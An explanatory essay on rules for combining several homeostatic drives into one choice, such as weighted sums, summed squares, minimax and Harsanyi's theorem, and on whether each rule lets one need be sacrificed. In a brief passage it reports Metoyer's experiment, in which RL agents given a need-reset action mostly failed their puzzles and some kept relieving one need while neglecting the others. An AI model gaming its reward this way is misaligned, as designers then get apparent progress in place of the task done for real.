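# Rules for combining several drives into one choice, and whether they let a need be sacrificed

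## What is a signed drive, and why is a rule needed to combine several?

A drive is the pull on an agent from a need that is away from its target level, called the setpoint. The agent can be an animal, a person, a robot or a program, and the need can be anything whose level rises and falls, such as food, water, rest or battery charge. The signed deviation is the current level minus the setpoint. It is negative when the agent has too little (a deficit), positive when it has too much (an excess) and zero when the need is exactly met.

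Suppose an animal does best with 10 units of food in its body. At 3 units, its signed deviation from this setpoint is −7, and the drive pulls it towards eating. At 17 units, the deviation is +7, and the drive pulls it away from eating. Water and rest have their own setpoints and drives.

An animal with a single drive has little to decide, but several drives conflict because almost anything the animal does serves one need at the expense of another. Walking to the river to drink makes it hungrier and more tired, and sleeping does nothing for its thirst. The animal can only do one thing at a time, so it needs an aggregation rule, a function or procedure that ranks the options by the deviations each would produce. Different rules can rank the same options differently. Some let a need fall to its floor (the lowest level it can reach, such as an empty store) as long as the other needs are met well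 enough. Others don't allow this, but they usually have some other drawback.

### Where the idea comes from

The setpoint comes from physiology. Claude Bernard, a nineteenth-century French physiologist, pointed out that the body's cells survive only if the fluid around them stays fairly stable. Walter Cannon named this steady state homeostasis in 1926 and, according to *Stratodynamics*, explained it by a loop in which a sensor detects the level of some variable, an effector acts once the level crosses a threshold, and the effect feeds back on the level. Curt Richter showed that behaviour can be part of the loop. Rats without adrenal glands lose salt in their urine and die within 10 to 15 days, but when Richter gave such rats a salt solution, they drank several times the normal amount and survived. Young and Brown tell this history in *Drives* and trace the word "drive" to mechanics, where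 it meant the energy that makes a machine go. Robert Woodworth brought the word into American psychology in 1918.

Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, turned the two ideas into a theory of learning, usually called drive reduction. In the version Hull set out in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries—1949*, an act that coincides with a fall in the signals of a need becomes more likely the next time the same stimulus appears. Hull also fitted a curve to hunger. The drive rises with the hours since the last meal, peaks at about 59 hours, and then falls as starvation weakens the animal. At around 100 hours, it is too weak to produce a response. This decline is a problem for anyone who wants drives to protect needs, because the drive weakens when the deficit is greatest. Most later models drop the decline and let the drive keep growing with the deviation.

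Hull's theory had three other problems. Animals eat and drink before they have any deficit. They work for things that reduce no need, such as a light that predicts food. And food injected into a vein does not reward them, although it reduces the need. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) revived Hull's idea by combining it with the mathematics of reinforcement learning, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, argued that the combination solves all three problems.

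Researchers still dispute whether bodies have setpoints. *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points* challenges the idea for blood calcium and blood glucose, two textbook cases. Some theorists prefer the term "settling point", a level at which opposing processes happen to balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can rewrite such a system mathematically as one with a setpoint, so the same arithmetic applies either way. The dispute hardly matters for an artificial agent, because its designer specifies the setpoint.

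Designers have two main reasons for giving artificial agents drives. One is practical. A household robot has to recharge, control its temperature, do the housework and replace worn parts, all with one body. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the same problem a foraging animal faces. The other reason is safety. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas) argues that an agent built to maximise some quantity without limit will keep increasing it at the expense of everything else, whereas an agent with setpoints can stop when it has enough. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) proposes a related drive without a setpoint for language-model agents. This adaptive internal drive would determine whether an agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing,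 which engineers now control with hand-written stopping and retry rules. So far Shkolnikov has tested only a tiny controller in a simulated dish.

The safety argument needs some care, because in one experiment a bounded goal did not by itself produce sensible behaviour. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with three needs (to explore, to pick things up, to open doors) on small grid puzzles and rewarded them for relieving those needs as well as for solving the puzzle. The reward for relief had a ceiling, so gaming it should not have been worthwhile. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs directly. On one puzzle, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without that action, but only 2 of 80 succeeded with it. The best possible behaviour would have used the reset once or twice and still solved the puzzle, so the failure came from the learning rather than the goal.

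### Why the sign matters

An agent needs the sign of each deviation to know which way to act, but if it adds up signed deviations, opposite ones cancel. Take an animal with deviations of +7 in food, 0 in water and −7 in rest. It is overfed and exhausted, yet its total is 0, the same as for an animal with every need met. Choosing the highest total would be even worse, because more food could then make up for any amount of lost sleep. Pihlakas likewise points out that eating twice the normal amount of food does not make up for having nothing to drink.

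Cancelling an excess against a deficit would be right if the body converted one into the other. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues built a simulated four-legged animal that needs two nutrients. In one version, its metabolism uses any excess of one nutrient to fill a deficit in the other, so +7 and −7 become 0 and 0. This changes the levels themselves, which leaves the aggregation rule nothing to cancel. In another version, without the conversion, the excess and the deficit both remain. Adding raw deviations amounts to assuming the first version's conversion for every pair of needs, including food and sleep.

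The remedy is to turn each deviation into a penalty before combining them. A penalty is a number that is zero at the setpoint and grows as the level moves away in either direction. The simplest is the absolute value, which is the deviation with its sign removed. The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) finds that most models with explicit drives use it. Squaring the deviation also works, since −7 and +7 both give 49.

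Goal programming, a branch of operations research that looks for solutions close to a set of targets, has a tidier device. It splits each deviation into two quantities, neither of them ever negative. In the notation of *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024),

f + n − p = t,

where f is the level, t the target, n the shortfall and p the excess. With a target of 10, a level of 3 gives n = 7 and p = 0, and a level of 17 gives n = 0 and p = 7. The direction stays on record while the penalty, n + p, can no longer cancel against anything. Aguilera Moreno (2026), in *Mixed Integer Goal Programming for Personalized Meal Optimization with User-Defined Serving Granularity*, builds a meal planner this way, in which 20 grams of protein over the target cost as much as 20 grams under it. (A designer could also charge the two sides differently.)

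### Three options, and rules that disagree about them

Penalties cure the cancellation but leave the choice of rule open. Suppose the animal's three needs all have a setpoint of 10 on a common scale, and it has three options, which would leave these deviations in food, water and rest:

- P = (0, 0, −7)
- Q = (−2, −2, −5)
- R = (−4, −4, −4)

P meets two needs perfectly but leaves all of its deviation in rest. R has a larger total deviation but spreads it equally across the needs. Q lies in between. In the table, a is a need's deviation with the sign removed, x is its level, w is a weight for its importance (here always 1), and Σ means "add up over the needs".

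| Rule | The agent picks the option with | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of absolute deviations | the smallest Σ w·a | 7 | 9 | 12 | P |
| Summed squares | the smallest Σ w·a² | 49 | 33 | 48 | Q |
| Concave utility (here the logarithm) | the largest Σ log x | 5.70 | 5.77 | 5.38 | Q |
| Minimax | the smallest largest a | 7 | 5 | 4 | R |
| Leximin | the smallest largest a; ties go to the second largest, and so on | 7, 0, 0 | 5, 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4 | R |
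| Lexical priority, food first | the smallest a for food; ties go to water, then rest | 0 | 2 | 4 | P |

Several of these rules are standard in goal programming. *An Efficient Application of Goal Programming to Tackle Multiobjective Problems* (Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes the weighted, lexicographic and minimax forms (it calls the last "Chebyshev") and adds one that uses straight-line distance from the targets. Straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of squares, so it gives the same ranking as the sum of squares when every need is in deficit, as here.

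The rules disagree because they weigh the changes between options differently. Moving from P to Q gives rest 2 units and takes 4 from food and water together. The plain sum counts every unit equally, so the move is a loss under that rule. Under summed squares, the 2 units of rest remove 24 points of penalty (49 − 25) because they reduce a large deviation, while the 4 units lost from food and water add only 8. Moving from Q to R gives rest 1 more unit, which removes 9 points but adds 24 through food and water, so summed squares picks Q. Minimax picks R because it counts only the worst deviation, which falls from 5 to 4. Lexical priority with food first picks P because food is fully met there, and water and rest don't affect the choice. If rest comes first, the same rule picks R.

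The logarithm is a concave utility, meaning each extra unit of a need's level adds less utility than the one before. It picks the same option as summed squares here, but partly by coincidence. It is the only rule in the table that depends on how far each level is above empty and ignores the distance to the setpoint. With setpoints of 20 and the same deviations, it would pick P.

All these comparisons also depend on the common scale. If the animal's rest were in hours and someone re-expressed it in minutes, the last deviation of each option would grow sixty-fold, the plain sums would come to 420, 304 and 248, and the first rule would switch from P to R even though nothing about the animal had changed. Such a change of units can also affect summed squares and minimax, but not lexical priority or the logarithm. Aguilera Moreno meets the same problem in the meal planner, where calorie targets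 run to the hundreds or thousands and fat targets to a few tens of grams, so calories would outweigh everything else. The planner therefore divides each deviation by its target, so that missing 2,000 kilocalories by 10 counts the same as missing 100 grams of protein by half a gram. That is a sensible convention, but it still involves a judgement about how much one need matters against another, as does every rule that adds needs together.

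### Agents that learn

The animal above knows what each option will do to it, but most artificial agents with drives have to learn this by trying the options. Reinforcement learning, the field that studies this kind of learning, has a few terms of its own.

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from situations to actions. For an agent with drives, the situation includes its own internal levels, so under the same policy it can go to food when it is hungry and to its nest when it is tired.

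After each action, the agent receives a reward, a single number that indicates how well it is doing. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which the reward is the fall in the total penalty over all needs. Confusingly, this literature calls that total the "drive". With summed squares, going from R to Q earns 48 − 33 = 15. An animal that is already at its setpoints and eats 3 more units earns −9. Because the agent receives only one number, the reward always contains some rule for combining the needs, even if the designer never considered it.

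The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of rewards over time. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states that the field's aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return.

Reinforcement learning is the search for that policy through repetition. The agent observes its situation, acts, observes the new situation and the reward, and adjusts its policy to make actions that led to a higher return more likely. The search is not guaranteed to find the policy, as Metoyer's agents showed.

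Besides expressing impatience, the discount factor here makes a temporary deficit lower the return. Suppose an animal with every need met lets its rest fall to −7 and then sleeps until it has fully recovered. Under summed squares the two rewards are −49 and +49. Without discounting they add up to 0, the same return as never having been tired. The undiscounted return depends only on the penalties at the start and the end, so an agent can leave a need in deficit for any length of time without lowering its return, provided it makes up the deficit before the end. With γ = 0.9, the same episode lowers the return by 4.9. Keramati and Gutkin proved in general that as long as γ is below 1, the policy with the highest return also has the smallest discounted sum of penalties along the way.

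## What counts as sacrificing a drive, and does a weighted sum prevent it?

Options P, Q and R all leave at least one need short of its setpoint, so a shortfall alone can't count as a sacrifice. An agent sacrifices a need when, for the sake of other needs, it lets that need fall to its floor or leaves it unserved without limit. Whether a rule allows this depends on which of three questions one asks:

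- Compensation test: would any gain in the other needs, however large, make the agent accept this need at its floor?
- Budget test: when the agent divides a fixed amount of time, money or effort among its needs, can one of them get nothing?
- Long-run test: as the agent keeps choosing, is there an upper limit on how long a need can go unserved?

A rule protects a need fully if the answers are no, no and yes. A rule can do well on one question and badly on another. An agent might be willing to give up all its sleep for a million units of food, and so fail the compensation test, yet always sleep well because it is never offered that much food. Another agent might alternate between a day spent only on food and a day spent only on water. It fails the budget test every day, but neither need waits more than a day.

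### Every need has a price

The weighted sum is the simplest rule to put through these tests. One version is for open-ended needs, which have no setpoint and for which more is always better. The agent multiplies each need's level by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total.

The weights act as exchange rates. If food has weight 1 and rest has weight 5, a unit of rest is worth 5 units of food, so an agent with 10 units of rest will give up all of it for anything over 50 units of food. Raising the weight of rest to 500 raises that threshold to 5,000 units, but the threshold stays finite for any finite weight. The rule therefore fails the compensation test for every need. Frommann (2026), in *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, calls the weighted sum "fully compensatory" for this reason. Frommann adds that engineers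 often expect weights to express their preferences, although a weight's effect also depends on how they scale the criteria and which options are available.

The compensation test is a little easier to pass if each need has a maximum. Suppose three needs each run from 0 to 10 and have weights 3, 1 and 1. Emptying the first need from full lowers the weighted sum by 30, and filling both of the others from empty raises it by only 20, so the agent refuses the trade. But once the first need has dropped to 6, emptying it lowers the sum by only 18, and the agent accepts. At most one need can have even this partial protection, because its weight has to exceed all the other weights combined.

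The budget test goes worse. Let two open-ended needs have weights 1.0 and 1.1, and give the agent 10 units to divide between them. If x units go to the second need, the total is

1.0 × (10 − x) + 1.1 × x = 10 + 0.1x,

which is largest when x = 10. An even split scores 10.5 and giving everything to the second need scores 11, so the first need gets nothing. Each unit moved to the second need adds 0.1 however much that need already has, so there is never a reason to stop partway. Economists call such a result a corner solution.

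*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* (Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert) lists as unsolved the problem of scaling several objectives so that one doesn't dominate the others. No choice of weights can solve it for a weighted sum of open-ended needs with a budget like this one. If the weights differ at all, the agent spends the whole budget on one need. If they are equal, every split scores 10, and the agent is indifferent between sharing evenly and leaving one need empty.

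### Balanced options that no weights select

In the budget example, an even split at least ties for first place when the weights are equal, but some balanced options can't even tie. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places, which provide food and water in the amounts (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). With weights w₁ for food and w₂ for water, the scores are 10w₁, 10w₂ and 4w₁ + 4w₂. For (4, 4) to match (10, 0), w₂ must be at least 1.5 times w₁. For it to match (0, 10), w₁ must be at least 1.5 times w₂. Both can hold only if both weights are zero, which would make the animal indifferent among all three places. So no useful weights pick (4, 4), although it is the only option that provides both food and water.

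The reason is clear if the three options are plotted with food on the horizontal axis and water on the vertical one. Points with the same score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The score rises as this line slides away from the origin, so the agent chooses the last option the line reaches. The point (4, 4) lies on the origin's side of the segment joining (10, 0) and (0, 10), so whatever the line's slope, it reaches (4, 4) before at least one of the two ends. A balanced option at (6, 6) would lie beyond the segment, and the agent would choose it as long as neither weight was more than 1.5 times the other.

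In multi-objective optimisation, an option is Pareto-optimal if no other option improves one need without making another worse, and the Pareto front is the set of all such options. All three of the animal's options are on it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines the convex hull as the set of policies that score highest under some choice of weights. The option (4, 4) is on the Pareto front but not in the convex hull.

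Frommann tested how much this matters on two artificial Pareto fronts, each a smooth curve of compromises between two criteria that both run from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On one curve, the compromises in the middle have a worse total than the ends, just as (4, 4) has a worse total of food and water than its rivals. The most balanced compromise scores about 0.56 on both criteria, for a total of 1.12, against 1 at either end. Frommann tried 99 different weights, and the weighted sum always chose an end, where one criterion is at its worst possible value. As the weight changed, the choice jumped straight from one end to the other. The second curve bends the other way, and there the weighted sum did reach compromises in the middle, though the curve's formula implies that about half of the 99 weights still lead to an end. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* likewise warns that a weighted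 sum tends towards extremes and is therefore risky when one doesn't know the shape of the front in advance.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) use this limitation in *Scalar reward is not enough* to argue against a proposal that maximising a single reward number could account for all of intelligence. Animals have to satisfy hunger, thirst and several other drives, and a weighted sum may be unable to express the trade-off that would serve them best.

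A good reply is that the agent could mix its options. If the animal tosses a coin each morning to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10), it averages 5 units of each, which beats (4, 4) on both needs. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that in reinforcement learning, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum under some positive weights if the agent may randomise. Without randomness, some Pareto-optimal policies don't maximise it under any weights. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that an agent with K objectives never needs to mix more than K non-random policies, even when its overall score is not a weighted sum.

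For drives, though, I think the average is often the wrong thing to look at.

Each day, the coin-tossing animal fully meets one need and leaves the other unmet, so it never has 5 units of both. Over any five days, there is about a 1 in 32 chance that every toss comes up food and the animal gets no water. Mixing works only if its stores can cover the gaps. The weighted sum also gives the agent no reason to mix. With equal weights, (10, 0), (0, 10) and every mixture of them tie, and with any other weights one of the extremes scores highest. Qiu and colleagues count this against the rule even where randomising is allowed, because a designer can't use the weights to select a particular mixture.

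### What a setpoint adds

The weighted sum does much better when the needs have setpoints the agent can reach. The agent then minimizes the weighted sum of absolute deviations from those setpoints. If the two needs, with weights 1.0 and 1.1, each have a setpoint of 10 and start at 0, the first 10 units still go to the second need. An eleventh unit there would exceed the setpoint and add 1.1 to the total, whereas giving it to the first need would subtract 1.0, so the agent switches to the first need. With 15 units to divide, the needs end up at 5 and 10, and with 20 both reach their setpoints.

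The setpoint provides the protection here, since a filled need stops attracting effort whatever its weight. But when resources run short, in this case at a budget of 10 or less, the first need again gets nothing. The same thing happened when the plain sum chose P, which leaves all 7 units of deficit in rest.

Continued scarcity does more damage. Suppose both needs start full at 10 and lose 6 units a day, and the agent can restore 10 units a day in total. Each day it restores the second need to 10 and has 4 units left for the first, which loses a net 2 units a day. The first need runs empty on the third day and every day after that. No rule could keep both needs full with only 10 units a day, but the weighted sum puts the entire shortage on one of them.

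Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, allows a more exact version of the long-run test. Suppose several kinds of job wait for one server, and each kind has a fixed cost per hour of waiting. The total cost per hour is a weighted sum of the queue lengths, so each queue corresponds to a deficit. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule*, describe the policy with the lowest average cost, the cμ rule. The server always works on the kind of job with the highest product of c, the cost of waiting, and μ, the rate at which it can finish such jobs. Neither number depends on how long the queue is or how long a job has waited, so the order of priority never changes. In the long run, then, minimising a weighted sum of deficits can amount to following a strict ranking of needs.

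Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, calculate how a fixed priority order affects the lowest class. In their model, patients arrive at random and one server treats them. With three classes, the top two of which each use a third of capacity, and a total load of 70% of capacity, their formula gives the lowest class an average time in the system of 8 average treatment lengths. At 99.9% of capacity, this rises to about 3,000, while the top two classes average only about 2.5 and 5.5. Above capacity, the lowest class's queue grows without limit, as long as the server can keep up with the higher classes.

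A weighted sum with setpoints keeps the average wait finite while there is spare capacity. Even then, it doesn't strictly pass the long-run test, because a long enough run of urgent arrivals can delay the lowest class by any amount. Whether that is a fault depends on the needs. Oz and colleagues recommend fixed priorities for overloaded hospitals because the alternative they studied, in which patients gain priority as they wait, makes even the most urgent cases wait too long.

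### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The weighted sum is popular despite these weaknesses. Frommann credits its simplicity and smoothness, and it is also easy to implement. It suits ordinary reinforcement learning too, because a single reward function can combine several rewards only as a weighted sum, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. There is also an argument that a rational agent facing uncertainty has to combine its drives by adding them.

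The economist John Harsanyi published it in 1955, about how to combine the interests of different people. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for any set of objectives, including the competing interests of one individual. It has three assumptions:

- The ranking of gambles by each need alone follows expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the utility of each outcome times its probability, added up.
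- The agent's overall ranking of gambles follows the same theory.
- If two gambles are equally good for every need taken separately, they are equally good overall. This is called Pareto indifference.

From these it follows that the overall value is a weighted sum of the needs' utilities, plus a constant.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that works by comparing gambles, and its central step carries over to an animal's needs. In one gamble, heads fills both food and water and tails empties both. In the other, heads fills food and empties water, and tails does the reverse. Judged by food alone, the gambles are the same, an even chance of full or empty, and the same goes for water. By Pareto indifference, the agent must value them equally. If V is the overall value, with food listed first, then

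½V(full, full) + ½V(empty, empty) = ½V(full, empty) + ½V(empty, full).

If we set V(empty, empty) to zero, then V(full, full) = V(full, empty) + V(empty, full), so having both food and water is worth exactly as much as having food alone plus having water alone. The rest of the proof extends this to levels in between.

The argument is weakest for drives at this same step. If an animal dies when either store is empty, the first gamble gives it an even chance of survival and the second kills it for certain. Pareto indifference requires valuing the two gambles equally, which would be absurd. The assumption is more plausible for people, Harsanyi's original subject, because one person can do well while another does badly, whereas food is of little use to an animal dying of thirst. Even for people it is controversial. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept such principles for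 outcomes that are certain but reject them for gambles, and that others reject the axioms of expected utility theory.

Pitis points out two further conditions. All the rankings must use the same probabilities, which is easy to arrange inside one agent. The weights must also be the same in every situation, so the weight on food can't rise as the animal gets hungrier. Growing urgency has to come from the utilities instead.

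The theorem allows that, because it doesn't specify how utility depends on the level of a need. The economist Amartya Sen objected on this basis that adding utilities is not the same as adding the quantities behind them, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept his objection. Suppose the utility of each need is the square root of its level. An even split of 10 units between two needs is then worth √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, while giving everything to one need is worth only √10 ≈ 3.16, although the levels add up to 10 in both cases. Harsanyi's argument supports adding the levels themselves only for an agent that is neutral about risk, meaning one that is indifferent between 10 units of food for sure and a coin toss for 20 or none.

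## When does summing squared deviations protect every drive?

Harsanyi's theorem allows a need to become more urgent as its deficit grows, and squaring each deviation before adding is a simple way to achieve this. If a need is 8 units below its setpoint, one more unit cuts its penalty from 64 to 49, a gain of 15. If it is only 2 units below, the same unit cuts the penalty from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. For very small amounts, the gain per unit is 2a, where a is the remaining deviation, so a need four times as far from its setpoint gains four times as much per unit. Under the plain sum, every unit gains 1 until the need reaches its setpoint.

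Suppose an animal is 8 units short of food and 4 short of water, and can obtain 6 units in total. Food offers the larger gain at first, so the first 4 units go there and bring it level with water. The animal then splits the last 2 units evenly and ends up 3 short of each. Algebra gives the same answer. If food gets x units, the penalty is

(8 − x)² + (4 − (6 − x))² = (8 − x)² + (x − 2)²,

which is smallest at x = 5. The plain sum is indifferent here among many splits, including one that fills water completely and leaves food 6 short.

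Squaring the deviations keeps unequal weights from starving a need. With weights of 1.0 and 1.1, two empty needs and 10 units to divide, the weighted sum gave everything to the second need, while weighted squares give about 4.8 units to the first and 5.2 to the second. A larger difference in weight can still make a need wait. If the second need has twice the weight, it gets the first 5 units. But the gain from serving a need shrinks to zero as the need approaches its setpoint, so every other need gets something before that one is full, provided the agent can divide its effort finely.

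Summed squares can also pick balanced options that no weighted sum would select. If both setpoints are 10, the animal choosing among places that offer food and water in the amounts (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) gets penalties of 100, 100 and 72, so it goes to the place offering (4, 4). Options with equal penalties lie on a circle centered on the setpoints, rather than on a straight line as with a weighted sum, and both extremes lie outside the circle through (4, 4).

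When resources stay short, the rule spreads the shortage across needs. For the two needs that each start at 10 and lose 6 units a day, while the agent can restore only 10 units a day in total, the weighted sum ran one empty on the third day. With equal weights, summing squares keeps both above zero until the fifth day. From then on, both run empty every day before the agent restores them. Whether that is better depends on whether the agent can survive an empty store.

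### Needs that cost more to serve

So far, a unit of every need has taken the same time to get. Suppose instead that a unit of food takes 1 hour and a unit of rest takes 3, that both needs are 10 units short, and that the animal has 20 hours. When food is *a* units short, time spent on it reduces the sum of squared deviations at a rate of 2*a* per hour. Time spent on rest reduces the sum a third as fast for the same deviation, because an hour yields only a third of a unit. The two rates are equal when rest is three times as far from its setpoint as food. The animal therefore spends 8 hours on food and 12 on rest, and ends up 2 units short of food and 6 units short of rest.

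In general, among the needs that get any effort, the remaining deviations are proportional to the effort it takes to restore one unit of each need. Suppose two needs both start 10 units below their setpoints, and one takes 20 times as much effort per unit as the other. The harder one gets no effort until the easier one is within half a unit of its setpoint.

Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, describe the same pattern in a model of feeding. An animal that can switch freely between two foods should first eat the one that supplies the nutrient it lacks most. Once its deficits reach a certain ratio, it should eat both foods so as to keep that ratio while the deficits shrink. The ratio depends on how much of each nutrient the foods supply. In their own simulated animal, eating and drinking reduce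 their deficits at the same speed, so the best ratio is one to one. (This assumes that switching costs nothing, and their main results concern what happens when it does.)

A designer can remove the bias by making each weight proportional to the effort it takes to meet one unit of the need. In the example, giving rest a weight of 3 leaves both needs 5 units short. Konidaris and Barto, in an early model of drives for learning agents, similarly gave priority to resources that were hard to reach. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) leave such priorities out of *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, partly because their agent learns how available each resource is. Learning this helps the agent plan, but it doesn't remove the bias, because the best plan under unweighted squares still leaves the needs that take more effort further behind.

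### The homeostatic drive function

Keramati and Gutkin use a more general formula, of which summed squares are one case. With a for a need's absolute deviation, the total drive is

D = (Σ a^p)^(1/q).

The agent raises each deviation to the power p, adds up the results and takes the q-th root to get D. Its reward is how much D falls. Setting p = 2 and q = 1 gives the sum of squared deviations, p = q = 2 gives the straight-line distance from the setpoints, and p = q = 1 gives the plain sum of deviations.

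Keramati and Gutkin require p to be larger than q and q to be larger than 1. Each condition produces a pattern that experimenters see in animals:

- With p above q, deprivation raises the value of a reward. Rats that have gone longer without food will press a lever more times for it.
- With q above 1, a deficit in one need lowers the value of serving another. Thirsty animals respond less to food, and hungry ones show less interest in sex.

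When p = 4 and q = 2, an animal with no thirst gets a reward of 36 − 25 = 11 for reducing its food deficit from 6 to 5, and 9 − 4 = 5 for reducing it from 3 to 2. If the animal is also 6 units short of water, the second reward drops to about 0.9, because the food deficit is now a small part of a large total. Under summed squares, where q = 1, that reward is 5 with or without thirst.

Publications differ in their notation and even in their conditions. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* gives the requirement with the root larger than the power. That must be a slip, since serving a lone need would then become less rewarding as its deficit grew. Laurencon and colleagues use straight-line distance, which is the borderline case p = q. In this case, deprivation still raises the value of food, but only if some other need is also away from its setpoint. If food is the only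 deficit, a mouthful is worth the same to a starving animal as to a slightly hungry one.

Taking the square root doesn't change which of several certain outcomes the agent prefers, since a larger sum always has a larger root. But it changes the size of the rewards, which matters when the agent weighs them against something else. Suppose an animal lacks only food, and getting each unit takes effort worth 2 points. Under summed squares, the animal eats until it is 1 unit short, where the gain per unit (2a for a deficit of a) no longer exceeds the effort. Under straight-line distance, a unit of food never gains more than 1 point, so the animal doesn't eat, however hungry it is.

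Extra rewards cause the opposite error. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus T to the reward for each portion. With squared deviations, a bonus of T on a portion of K units has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), so a bonus of 2 points per unit makes the animal overeat by 1 unit. The formula protects the intended setpoints only if the agent gets no other reward for going past them.

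Taking the square root also changes an animal's attitude to risk. Suppose an animal is 6 units short of food and can either have 3 units for certain or toss a coin for 6 or nothing. Under summed squares, the certain option leaves a penalty of 9 and the gamble an average penalty of 18, so the animal avoids the gamble. Under straight-line distance, both options leave an average penalty of 3, so it is indifferent. The same arithmetic applies across days. Under summed squares, being 3 short on each of two days gives a total penalty of 18, compared with 36 for being 6 short on one day and full on the other. Under straight-line distance, the total is 6 either way.

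Keramati and Gutkin confirmed the preference for safety in a simulation with two compartments that supplied the same amount of energy on average. The agent learned to stay in the one with the steadier supply. In another simulation, agents learned from scratch to move a single internal level up or down by one unit at a time. One agent started 30 units from the setpoint and never went more than 40 units from it in a million steps. Among 100,000 agents that each took 1,500 steps, the furthest any went was 61 units. An agent can only get far from the setpoint by moving the wrong way many times in a row, and each wrong move brings a punishment that makes the agent less likely to repeat it. This result is reassuring about exploration, but the agents had only one need, so the simulation didn't test whether they would sacrifice one need for another.

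### Rewards that cancel over time

The animal that let its rest run down and then recovered had an undiscounted return of 0, because rewards for falls in the drive cancel over time. Over three steps, they add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃.

Everything in the middle cancels, however many steps there are. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping.

Discounting brings the middle back. With discount factor γ, the same three steps give

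D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂) − γ²D₃.

Each drive along the way now lowers the return, though only slightly if the agent is patient. At γ = 0.9, D₁ and D₂ have weights of 0.1 and 0.09, and the final drive D₃ has a weight of 0.81. At γ = 0.99, the weights are about 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98. In a short episode, an agent can therefore neglect its needs most of the time and still do well if it catches up just before the end. Keramati and Gutkin's proof about discounting covers only paths that end at the setpoint, where the last term is zero. Laurencon and colleagues prove a version for an agent that lives forever and so has no last step.

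The formula leads Keramati and Gutkin to predict that animals will take gains before losses. Suppose an animal that is 3 units short of food will gain 3 units and lose 3, and can choose which comes first. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the animal gains first, its squared deviation falls from 9 to 0 and then rises back to 9, so its return is 9 − 8.1 = 0.9. If it loses first, its squared deviation rises from 9 to 36 and then falls back to 9, so its return is −27 + 24.3 = −2.7. An agent that didn't discount would have no preference.

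Telescoping also caps the agent's return at the starting drive, D₀, because every later term is subtracted and none is negative. In Metoyer's experiment, the three needs start at 0.5 each and have setpoints of 0, so the cap is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, however often the agent resets its needs or relieves the same one. Nine trained agents kept relieving one need while the other two rose to their maximum. Their average return was −0.94, so the return did penalise the neglect.

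*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior (2025)* uses the same kind of reward, multiplied by a constant. The constant doesn't change how much the agent's own needs count relative to each other, but it sets how much they count relative to any other reward.

### Where the protection ends

In the budget examples, the agent could divide its effort as finely as it liked. Many real choices are all or nothing, and in those an agent that minimizes the sum of squared deviations can sacrifice a need entirely.

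Suppose three needs have levels from 0 to 10 and setpoints of 10. One option leaves deviations of (0, 0, −10), and the other leaves (−6, −6, −6). The squared deviations sum to 100 for the first and 108 for the second. The rule selects the lower sum, so it fills two needs and empties the third, even though the second option would have kept every need at 4.

Summed squares fail the compensation test because the penalty for an empty need is finite. Losing the last unit, which moves the deviation from −9 to −10, adds 19 points to the penalty. That is a large increase, but improvements elsewhere can offset it. A logarithmic utility would rule out this trade because the logarithm falls without limit as a level approaches zero, while a square-root utility would allow it.

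Giving a need more weight protects it only partly. With the weights 3, 1 and 1 from the previous section, the weighted sum would still empty the first need to fill the other two, if they were empty and the first need's level was below about 6.7. Summed squares would make the same trade below about 4.2.

This example shows a limit of the argument for squaring in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Pihlakas compares safety objectives to soft constraints, which an agent may trade off up to a point, and argues that squaring makes large violations "increasingly similar to hard constraints". The argument has some force for needs whose deviation can grow without limit, because at a deviation of 1,000, a further unit adds about 2,000 points to the penalty, and few ordinary gains are worth that much. But a store that holds 10 units runs out long before the penalty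 for a further unit gets that high. A hard constraint against an empty store would rule out (0, 0, −10), which is the option that summing squares selects.

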